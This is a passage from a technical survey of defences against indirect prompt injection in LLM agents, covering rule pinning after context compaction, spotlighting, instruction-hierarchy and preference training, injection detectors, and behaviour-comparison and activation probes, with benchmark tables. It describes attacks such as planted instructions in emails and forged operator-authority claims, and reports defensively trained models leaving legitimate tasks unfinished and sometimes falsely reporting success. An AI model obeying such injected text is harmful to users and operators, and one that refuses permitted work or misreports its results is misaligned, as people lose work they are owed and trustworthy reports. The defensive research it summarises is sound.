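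None of the seven models broke a pinned rule in the main experiment, even in trials with planted text. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. The number of pinned tokens grows with the number of rules, but not with the length of the conversation. In a separate test, a relevant rule still worked when Chen pinned it among 15 irrelevant ones.

A defence could also prevent violations by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen tested seven requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or making a small purchase. Three models completed 99% of these tasks with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Chen suggests that pinning may have made the rule clearer, but the agents with pinned rules also had a much shorter context to read, which could explain part of the improvement.

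Pinning a rule offers no measurable advantage over putting it in the system message, when the developer can do that. In a comparison on three models, both methods cut violations from 40% to zero. Marking outside text as untrusted data gave a rate of 43%, because a warning about other text can't restore a missing rule. Pinning is useful for rules that come from the conversation, memory or a policy document.

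Chen identifies two weaknesses. The first is that the framework must extract the rule as a sentence it can quote, which excludes unstated expectations. The second, more serious weakness is that agents broke a pinned rule in 17% of 60 trials when recent text falsely claimed the operator's authority to change the rules. Labelling the rule as the operator's and impossible to override only reduced this to 10%, because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a false one. Chen proposes a separate channel for the operator's changes, outside the text the model reads, but how to build one remains an open problem.

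Pinning could help an attacker if the framework pinned an instruction from a stranger's email, because the instruction would then return after every compaction. The code that chooses what to pin therefore has to check who wrote the text.

In *Ghost in the Context* (2026), Santos-Grueiro independently proposed a similar defence, SafeContext, which also pins the information that controls the agent's behaviour. According to Chen, that work deals with "policy-carriage failures", a broader class of errors, such as deleting a rule, in how software assembles the context for a model's decision. The overlap suggests that pinning is a natural fix, but it does not independently confirm Chen's figures.

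### One compaction in the email assistant

Suppose the company is investigating a fault in one of its products. An employee asks the assistant to go through customers' reports and send its findings to an engineer. This first message also tells the assistant never to email anyone outside the company during this job, because the company hasn't announced the fault yet. The rule can't go in the permanent system message, since the assistant normally has to reply to customers.

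Each report takes eight messages and about 1,000 tokens. The developer has set summarising to begin at 20,000 tokens, which the history reaches after 20 reports, or 160 messages. LangChain keeps the latest 20 messages, leaving about 17,500 tokens to summarise. By default, the summariser receives at most 4,000 of these. If the middleware drops the oldest messages to meet that limit, the summariser receives about four reports from late in the morning and never receives the rule.

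The resulting summary may be accurate about everything the summariser read. It might record that the assistant is reviewing fault reports and sending findings to an engineer. Later, a colleague takes over the conversation and asks the assistant to answer a customer who wants to know whether the product is safe. The developer's rule permits the reply because the address is on the customer's record. Nothing left in the context forbids it, so the assistant may well describe the fault.

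Switching off the 4,000-token limit would give the summariser the rule, but the summary could still omit it, as it did in many of Chen's trials. With pinning, code stores the employee's sentence at nine o'clock and adds it back after the summary. When the colleague asks for a reply to the customer, the model has the original rule in its context and can explain why it should not send the email. At 47 tokens, the pinned rule would take up about a quarter of one percent of the 20,000 tokens that triggered compaction.

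None of the general-purpose middleware in LangChain's catalogue pins a rule in this way, but a developer can write a wrap-style hook that adds the stored sentence to the system message before each model call. The employee would also need a reliable way to mark the sentence as a rule, such as a separate field for standing instructions.

### Where each rule belongs

Permanent rules belong in the system message. For the support assistant, these include its job description, the tone of its replies and the developer's two rules about customers. They should be few and short, because the model reads them at every step.

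Rules that apply to one conversation or one customer need repeating. The request to see every refund reply before it goes out and the ban on outside email during the fault investigation are good candidates for pinning. The staff note about the account holder's brother applies to one customer and may change, so the assistant should look up the record again just before it drafts a reply. The current note is then recent in the model's context when it writes.

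A rule belongs in code if breaking it once would do serious harm and a program can check it. The ban on outside email qualifies, since code can compare the recipient's address with the company's domain and refuse to send. The model should still have the rule in its context, or it may keep attempting emails that the code will block. A program can't easily tell whether a reply to an approved address hints at the fault. The rule against hinting at the fault therefore has to stay in the context, and an employee should read the drafts if a mistake would do serious harm.

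## Marking untrusted text and choosing a model trained to resist it

A pinned rule reappears after every summary, but a customer's email in the same context may still contradict it. Developers can influence which one the model follows by changing how they present outside text, or by picking a model trained to ignore instructions in such text. Changing the presentation adds almost no overhead and is possible with any model, but it often doesn't work very well. Training usually protects better, but it can make the agent worse at its job.

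### Delimiters, marks and encoding

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to make outside text look different from the developer's instructions. In each, the system message explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

- *Delimiting* puts a special symbol before and after the text.
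- *Datamarking* repeats a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so the model meets the reminder at every word.
- *Encoding* converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which turns it into an unreadable-looking string of characters. A capable model can still decode it.

The Microsoft team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed that instruction more than half the time. A plain warning in the system message made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

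Datamarking did not reduce performance on four ordinary language benchmarks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on encoded text because it made decoding mistakes. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for stronger models, such as GPT-4, and datamarking for the rest. They advised against relying on delimiters, which an attacker could imitate. Code should remove the developer's chosen symbol from incoming text before inserting it as a marker.

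Those models date from 2023, and a demand for one keyword is a very simple attack. Google later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of an injected command, which made the model less likely to recognise it. This is less reassuring than the original explanation, that the marks tell the model where text came from, because the protection would then depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens, and Google expected poor results in some languages.

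*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested delimiters on agents that use tools. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool results contain injections. The last column shows how often they succeeded when the user's request was repeated after each tool result.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Request repeated |
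|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 43.9% | 34.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 11.7% | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8% | 0.9% | 3.8% |

Delimiters did not help Gemma or Nemotron, but they stopped most of the attacks that had worked on Qwen. Qwen was already the most resistant of the three, so delimiters may help mainly when a model has learned to respond to them. The researchers ran each test once and did not try datamarking or encoding, the two variants that had done best in 2024.

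In the support assistant, a wrap-style hook could mark the text that `read_email` returns. The model has to copy the sender's address exactly into its call to `find_customer`, and marks in the middle of an address could cause errors. Having code extract the address before marking the rest would be safer.

### Repeating the user's request

The reminder in the last column is sometimes called prompt sandwiching. The framework restates the task in a user message after every tool result, so the trusted request is the last thing the model reads before it acts. This should help against context dilution as well as injection, as Phan and colleagues' results with repeated questions suggest.

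The benefit in Dhouib and colleagues' tests was modest and uneven. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, the reminder lowered the attack success rate for Nemotron and Qwen but raised it from 53.4% to 56.1% for Gemma.

The reminder also interfered with ordinary work. On a test of tool use over several turns, without any attacks, Gemma's score fell from 57% to 33% and Nemotron's from 30% to 19%. The tested version kept repeating the first request of the conversation, which may have drawn the models back to it after the user had moved on. If so, repeating the latest request would do less damage. But Nemotron's score also fell from 21.3% to 12.9% on a benchmark of workplace tasks, where this explanation seems less likely. Developers should therefore measure the effect on real tasks before adopting the reminder.

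### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool results. The model was still meant to follow lower-priority instructions that were consistent with higher-priority ones. For example, if a developer sets it up as a car sales assistant, it should speak Spanish when a user asks, but ignore or refuse a request to sell a car for a dollar.

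To make training examples with compatible instructions, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. To produce indirect injections, they trained a second model to write instructions into web search results and rewarded it for misleading the first. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the target answers more probable, and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

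Training on these examples improved robustness on every main test, by up to 63%, compared with the same training without them. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the examples, including injections through tools other than web search. A system message describing the order of priority helped far less. The trained model also refused some requests unnecessarily, mainly harmless ones written to look like attacks.

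Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate, a large simplification that they identified as something to refine later.

A successor, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026), extends the order to five levels. Its training objective also weights violations by seriousness, so a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts for more than a conflict near the bottom of the order.

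This kind of training makes the framework's labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is a security requirement because a model trained on roles gives more influence to any text under a privileged role. The example prompts in Hines and colleagues' paper placed the untrusted document inside a system message. A model trained on the hierarchy would give that document the developer's authority. LangChain returns the output of `read_email` as a tool message, but a developer loses that label by pasting an email into a hand-built prompt or saving a summary of several emails as a user message.

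### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (2024) comes closer to the parameterised query that Willison hoped for. The application passes its instructions and data separately to a front end, which marks each part with reserved tokens. The front end also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge the boundary.

The model also has to learn what the boundary means. StruQ starts with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and teaches it to follow only those in the instruction part of the prompt. Some training examples have an extra instruction planted in the data, and the target answer responds only to the original instruction. Training raises the probability of the target answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

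The resulting models resisted a wide range of human-written attacks and lost little of their usefulness. They also resisted attacks generated by an optimisation algorithm better than before, but were not immune. Unlike a database, which enforces the boundary between commands and data in code, StruQ uses code only to delete reserved tokens and relies on the model's training to make it ignore instructions in the data.

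### Preference training

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two channels but trains the model on pairs of answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function and the data ends with an unrelated question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer provides the function, and the rejected one answers the question. A program can build thousands of these examples by joining pieces of text, without human labelling.

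SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *p₀* is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

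*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the success rate of both hand-written and optimised attacks to about zero. It then describes attacks designed around the models' architecture that broke defences of this type.

Because the formula rewards only the gap between the two answers, training can make the good answer less likely, a side effect that Dhouib and colleagues analyse. Suppose, with unrealistically round numbers, that the original model gave the good answer a probability of 40% and the bad one 20%. If training lowers these to 30% and 5%, the loss improves, because the good answer is now six times as likely as the bad one instead of twice as likely. The loss also doesn't directly penalise the model for changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

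SecAlign++, the training method for the MetaSecAlign model that lost most of its protection in long documents, makes three changes. It gives untrusted text its own role, varies where the injection appears, and uses the original model's responses as the good and bad answers. Its training examples still contain no tool calls, so an agent's protection depends on the training generalizing from single documents to tool results.

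Dhouib and colleagues trained their own SecAlign++ models and found that the results depended on when they stopped training. Extending Nemotron's training from 313 to 625 steps cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%. But the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, so anyone choosing by attack success rate alone would have picked the damaged model.

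### When a tool result contains an instruction the agent needs

An agent sometimes can't do its job without following an instruction from outside. For example, when a user asks it to change an account password, the website may require it to first enter a code from the user's inbox. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, an undefended Gemma fetched the code and finished the task. A version with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task without help.

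They give seven such examples for Gemma, none involving an attack. For example, a course website requires a syllabus before enrolment can open, or an error message names the correct record to use. The original model completed all seven tasks. The SecAlign++ model left four unfinished, and a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning left all seven unfinished, sometimes while reporting success. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the failure, so the cases don't show how common it is. The cause they suggest is plausible. The training examples repeatedly penalise a model for acting on instructions in outside text and hardly ever reward it for doing so. The simplest rule the model could learn from them is to treat tool results as information and never act on directions they contain.

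RAISED tries to prevent this by changing both the examples and the objective. The model to be protected first writes its own practice tasks. Each task has a small simulated world, three to six working tools, a user's request and a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled. In many tasks, the model must act on something a tool returns, such as a missing step or a corrected target. Some of these legitimate instructions are written like injections, so the model can't use style to tell them apart.

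The model then solves each task, and the researchers keep the successful runs. In a separate call, the model writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request. The final set has 10,000 runs.

Training uses self-distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to imitate the original. At each token the original wrote, the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens when the context was clean. The copy sees either the same clean context or one with injections, and training minimises the difference between its probabilities and the recorded ones:

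loss = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

The sum runs over possible next tokens *v*, where *q* is the original model's probability for each token and *p* is the copy's. To save space, the researchers stored the 256 most likely tokens and grouped the rest. This training keeps the copy close to its old behaviour on clean contexts. It also teaches the copy to respond to an injected context as if the injection were absent, while still following useful directions in the same tool result.

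In each pair of results in the table, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% / 84.5% | 1.1% / 77.3% | 1.0% / 83.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% / 61.7% | 1.0% / 45.6% | 1.6% / 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% / 48.5% | 4.0% / 50.2% | 0.5% / 50.2% |
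| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% / 25.0% | 7.8% / 22.2% | 1.9% / 25.0% |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 5.8% / 88.7% | 1.9% / 88.7% | 0.9% / 87.3% |
| Qwen, AgentDyn | 4.2% / 66.7% | 1.5% / 70.0% | 0.1% / 68.3% |

RAISED's advantage is clearest with Gemma on AgentDyn, which includes legitimate third-party instructions. With Qwen, the advantage is small. Plain delimiters, which require no training, did about as well on that model. With them, 0.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn, and Qwen completed slightly more tasks than it did with RAISED.

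Much of the benefit seems to come from the choice of examples. When the researchers stopped steering the practice tasks towards useful directions in tool results, Gemma's completion rate fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. These lower rates were close to those from self-distillation on an existing dataset.

All these attacks were fixed in advance. The team also tried a program that adapts its attacks to the model, but the program mostly received no signal to learn from, so they rightly didn't count its failure as evidence of security. The practice injections can't be tailored to the user's request, because their writer never saw it, whereas a real attacker who emails a support desk can guess that somebody will ask for a reply. A model trained to copy its own earlier behaviour also keeps its earlier mistakes.

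RAISED also gives the model no rule for deciding which directions are legitimate. Suppose `find_customer` returns a message that a record has moved to a new address. The assistant should look there, but it should be suspicious of the same sentence in a customer's email. A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having `find_customer` follow the move and return the right record.

### Injection results for current models

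A company that rents a model can't retrain it and has to judge it by test results. Many of these appear in system cards, in which AI companies report their tests of a new model. VentureBeat considered Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 unusual because it gave separate injection results for each setting. The figures below for Google's and OpenAI's models come from the system cards of Anthropic, a competitor, although the security firm Gray Swan made the benchmarks.

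The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Digital Applied (2026) covers Claude Fable 5, and the summary site *Prompt Injection Robustness* covers Claude Mythos Preview. The oldest figures are in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Other safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
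|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Probably on | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off; on | 7.03%; 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
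| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off; on | 78.6%; 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's ART benchmark | 1; 100 | Unclear | 0.6%; 4.8% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Google's Gemini models | Gray Swan's ART benchmark | 100 | Unclear | Up to 75.6% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2025 | 1; 10; 100 | Unclear | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
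| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2025 | Up to 100 | Unclear | Up to 92% | The Decoder |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a single figure for a model means little. Attacks never worked in the coding test, but after 200 attempts they usually worked when the same model operated a graphical interface. Comparing results from different tests can be just as misleading. The later coding attacks may have been harder, so their higher success rate against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6 doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models became easier to fool.

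Fable 5's 0.41% is probably a rate per attempt, because Digital Applied compares it with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat identifies as the rate for single attempts with safeguards on. If so, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds would be higher.

Opus 5's result of zero in the browser is a major improvement on the 31% that VentureBeat's headline gave for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. The OpenAI and Google figures are much less useful now, because both companies have released newer models. The *LongPIBench* result for GPT-5.6 is more recent, but that test used documents, not agents. Anthropic has also released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card has a section on injection in agents, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company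 choosing a model should start with the newest system card.

### Choosing models for an agent

The most relevant result is from a test that resembles the agent's job. The support assistant calls tools and reads email, so a general agent test is a better guide than a coding or browsing test. Results after many attack attempts matter more than results after one, because a stranger can email a support desk as often as they like. A model can also resist attacks by refusing to act, so the company should check that it still completes real tasks, including some where a tool result supplies a necessary step.

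A model's price and size are poor guides to how well it resists injection. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, single attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 4.6 (12.0% with extended thinking) than against the larger Opus 4.6 (17.8%). Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model from a cheaper range can be a sensible choice.

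An agent may also use more than one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. Judging by the coding results, attacks succeed about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. If that is right, a low average attack success rate for Fable is a poor guide to the risk in sessions where another model answers.

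Developers create the same problem when they choose a cheap backup for when the main model is unavailable, or a cheap model to summarise old messages. If an injection misleads the summariser, its instruction may reach the main model without the marks or the tool role that identified it as untrusted. It would then be part of the agent's own history, where Patlan and colleagues found planted text most effective.

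The company should therefore test every model that reads outside text, using the same injections and the same real tasks. It should also record which model handled each call, so it can tell after an incident whether the main model or a backup failed. If a backup is much weaker, the assistant can stop and leave the email for an employee.

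## Filtering tool results before the model reads them

A company that doesn't want to rely only on the main model's training can filter each tool result before the model reads it. The filter can block the result, remove part of it or raise an alarm. Most filters contain a detector, which is a classifier or language model that judges whether text contains an injection. Most also work with a model the company rents, because they leave the main model unchanged.

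### Where the filter has to sit

At the support desk, a customer's email enters the context only after the employee makes a request and the model calls `read_email`. A check on the employee's message can't find an injection in that email, or in a web page that another agent fetches three steps later. LangChain has a hook that runs before the agent starts, which it suggests for jobs such as authentication and rate limiting, but a filter for tool results needs one of the later hooks.

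| Hook | When it runs | Can it filter a page fetched at step three? |
|---|---|---|
| `before_agent` | Once, at the start of each request | No |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Yes, before the page joins the history |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | Yes, in the message list |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Yes, usually for that call only |
| `after_model` | After each model response | No, the model has already read it |
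| `after_agent` | Once, at the end | No, the agent has already acted |

The best place for the filter is usually `wrap_tool_call`, where it can clean a result before the framework saves it. If a filter cleans only the copy that goes to the main model, the summariser may later read the original. A filter on tool calls still misses tool descriptions and any memory the framework loads without calling a tool.

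LangChain's ready-made filter for personal data, `PIIMiddleware`, checks only user messages by default, and developers have to turn on checks of tool results separately, according to LangChain. The filter looks for items such as email addresses and card numbers, but not for injections, and can stop the run or redact, mask or hash what it finds. Masking card numbers in customers' emails would leave less for an attacker to steal through an injection, but masking email addresses would break the support assistant, which needs the sender's address for `find_customer`.

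NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, has LangChain middleware that runs "input rails" before every model call and "output rails" after every response. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* guide, the input rails skip tool results, even though they run at the right time to check them, and no rail inspects the arguments of a tool call. The middleware can therefore check the employee's request at every step without ever checking the customer's email. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's final response as a safeguard, but at the support desk, `send_reply` has already sent the email by then. A developer who uses NeMo here also needs a detector in `wrap_tool_call`.

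### Small trained classifiers

The detectors that need the least compute are small classifiers that score each text and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them on the kind of text that agents read. Liu collected harmless tool results by running the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, without a model. Liu collected injected results by repeating the calls with attacks planted in the data. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

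The table's first two numeric columns use each detector's default threshold. The last three show how many injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
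| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A task usually involves several tool results, so a detector that flags 30% of them can block more than half of all tasks. One of PIGuard's false alarms was a message confirming that a password had changed.

PIGuard had the highest BIPIA score of these detectors but is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught them in τ-bench no more often than attacks it had never seen. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on text in the style of tool results. These results fit well with Liu's conclusion that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data.

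False-alarm rates were much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks. A developer can therefore learn a lot about a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on a few thousand of the agent's own harmless tool results. The detection rates are probably too high, because Liu used fixed attacks and set each threshold on the test data.

### A language model as detector

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the detector. The model checks each tool result for an injection and, if it finds one, copies out the injected text. Code then finds that passage in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent continues with what is left.

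The team tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. An attack counted as successful if any of four wordings worked.

| Filter | False alarms | Injections missed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
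| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 followed the injected instructions in over half of these attacks when it acted as an agent, but detected nearly all of them when asked only to look for injections. The classifier's false-alarm rate is close to the one Liu measured, which makes both figures more credible.

The detector has to be a capable model. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. With step-by-step reasoning, it missed 76% of the injections instead. Limited capability may explain why two models Liu tested as detectors, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught only 55% to 57% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-alarm rate.

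PromptArmor needs at least one extra model call for each tool result. Its detector reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. An automated search for better attacks succeeded only 0.34% of the time, though human testers might succeed more often.

### Keeping only the data the task needs

A filter can also work without recognising injections. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system that, before each tool call, has a model specify what data the call should return, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts only that data from the result. If the agent needs a date, it receives only the date, without any instructions that surrounded it.

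The first step can't protect an agent that needs a whole email, so a second step gives the text to a model and checks whether the model calls a tool. If it does, the model removes the passage that triggered the call. The table shows the effect of both steps together on AgentDojo against the most successful of three attacks.

| Agent model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
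|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

Yu and colleagues' two-step filter severely reduces the number of harmless tasks completed, although they call the number completed under attack competitive. This loss matters for a support desk because most of its email is harmless. The second step causes much of the loss by mistaking normal data for a trigger. When Qwen3 used only the extraction step and could see the whole conversation, it completed 72.2% of harmless tasks, and about 1% of attacks succeeded on average. The two steps together need at least three extra model calls for each tool result.

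The support assistant gets part of the benefit of filtering without extra work if its customer lookup leaves out unneeded fields. Code can't filter an email this way, because the assistant has to read the complaint to answer it.

### Comparing behaviour with and without the suspect text

An injection in a tool result is mainly dangerous if it changes what the agent does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, test for that change by re-running the agent's next step:

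1. After a tool result arrives, the system saves the agent's state and notes the action the model proposes.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the result is trying to control the agent. The model quotes any passages that do and names the action they call for.
3. Code cuts out those passages, and the model chooses its next action again, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question.

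No tool runs during these comparisons. The main score measures how far the proposed action depends on the suspect passages:

dependence = (share of runs proposing the action with the passages) − (share proposing it without them)

The tested version uses one run of each kind, so the score is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it survives. Suppose the support assistant reads an email and proposes looking up a different customer. If it doesn't propose this without the passage, the passage was probably the cause. The system raises an alarm if the action named in step 2 also disappears. It can also raise one when the influence builds up over three tool results, or when an action it linked to an earlier passage appears later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

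None of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max, and the agents completed 76.1% of tasks under attack on average. With a sample of this size, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. The system intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 78.4% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 85.6% to 80.4% for Qwen3-Max.

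Protection was weaker in a separate test with long tasks, where the injection took effect much later or arrived in pieces. In that test, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the system interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks. With the system running, harmless tasks took an average of 38 seconds instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens. The delay may be acceptable for email but would be annoying in a live chat.

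### Reading the model's internal state

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, look for injections inside the model. They use a probe, a simple classifier like those Ye and colleagues used to study roles. It reads the model's internal activity just after the model has read the context and just before it starts to respond:

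score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is a list of numbers that represents this activity, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A score near 1 means the latest tool result probably contains an injection.

The team trained probes for eight open-weight models and tested them on attacks, tasks and system messages not in the training data. The probes scored a random injected case higher than a random clean one 93% to 98% of the time. These figures are slightly inflated because the team used the same test cases to choose which layer of each model to report.

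The models often obeyed injections that were detectable in their internal activity. So when the score is high, Dong and colleagues insert a short passage of reasoning about injections at the start of the model's own reasoning. The table compares this with adding a plain reminder after every tool result. In each pair, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

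| Model | No defence | Reminder every time | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The probe clearly helps the smaller models. For the two largest, the reminder works almost as well and is much easier to add.

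A probe takes very little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see those activations, but it could run a small open model alongside and probe that instead. A probe on Qwen3 8B detected injections in other models' transcripts about as well as those models' own probes.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tests of detectors usually contain many attacks, whereas an agent at work may meet very few. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tool results is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of those with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million results:

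- 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That makes about 105 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

where *r* is the share of results that are malicious, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate. At sixty emails a day and three tool results per email, the support desk would get about two false alarms a day and one malicious result every eight weeks or so. The answer depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. If 1 in 100 results were malicious, there would be only about one false alarm for each true one.

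A detector's alarms are less reliable when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were correct when one input in ten was an injection, but only 7% were correct when the rate was one in a thousand. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that examine an agent's finished sessions. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, one detector with a respectable overall score raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of mixed test sets.

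Published tests are also too small to show that a detector is good enough. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on τ-bench's 1,533 harmless results, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.2%. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 results were malicious, it could raise more than 30 false alarms for each malicious result it caught. A developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless results without a false alarm to be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

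### Blocking, cleaning or flagging

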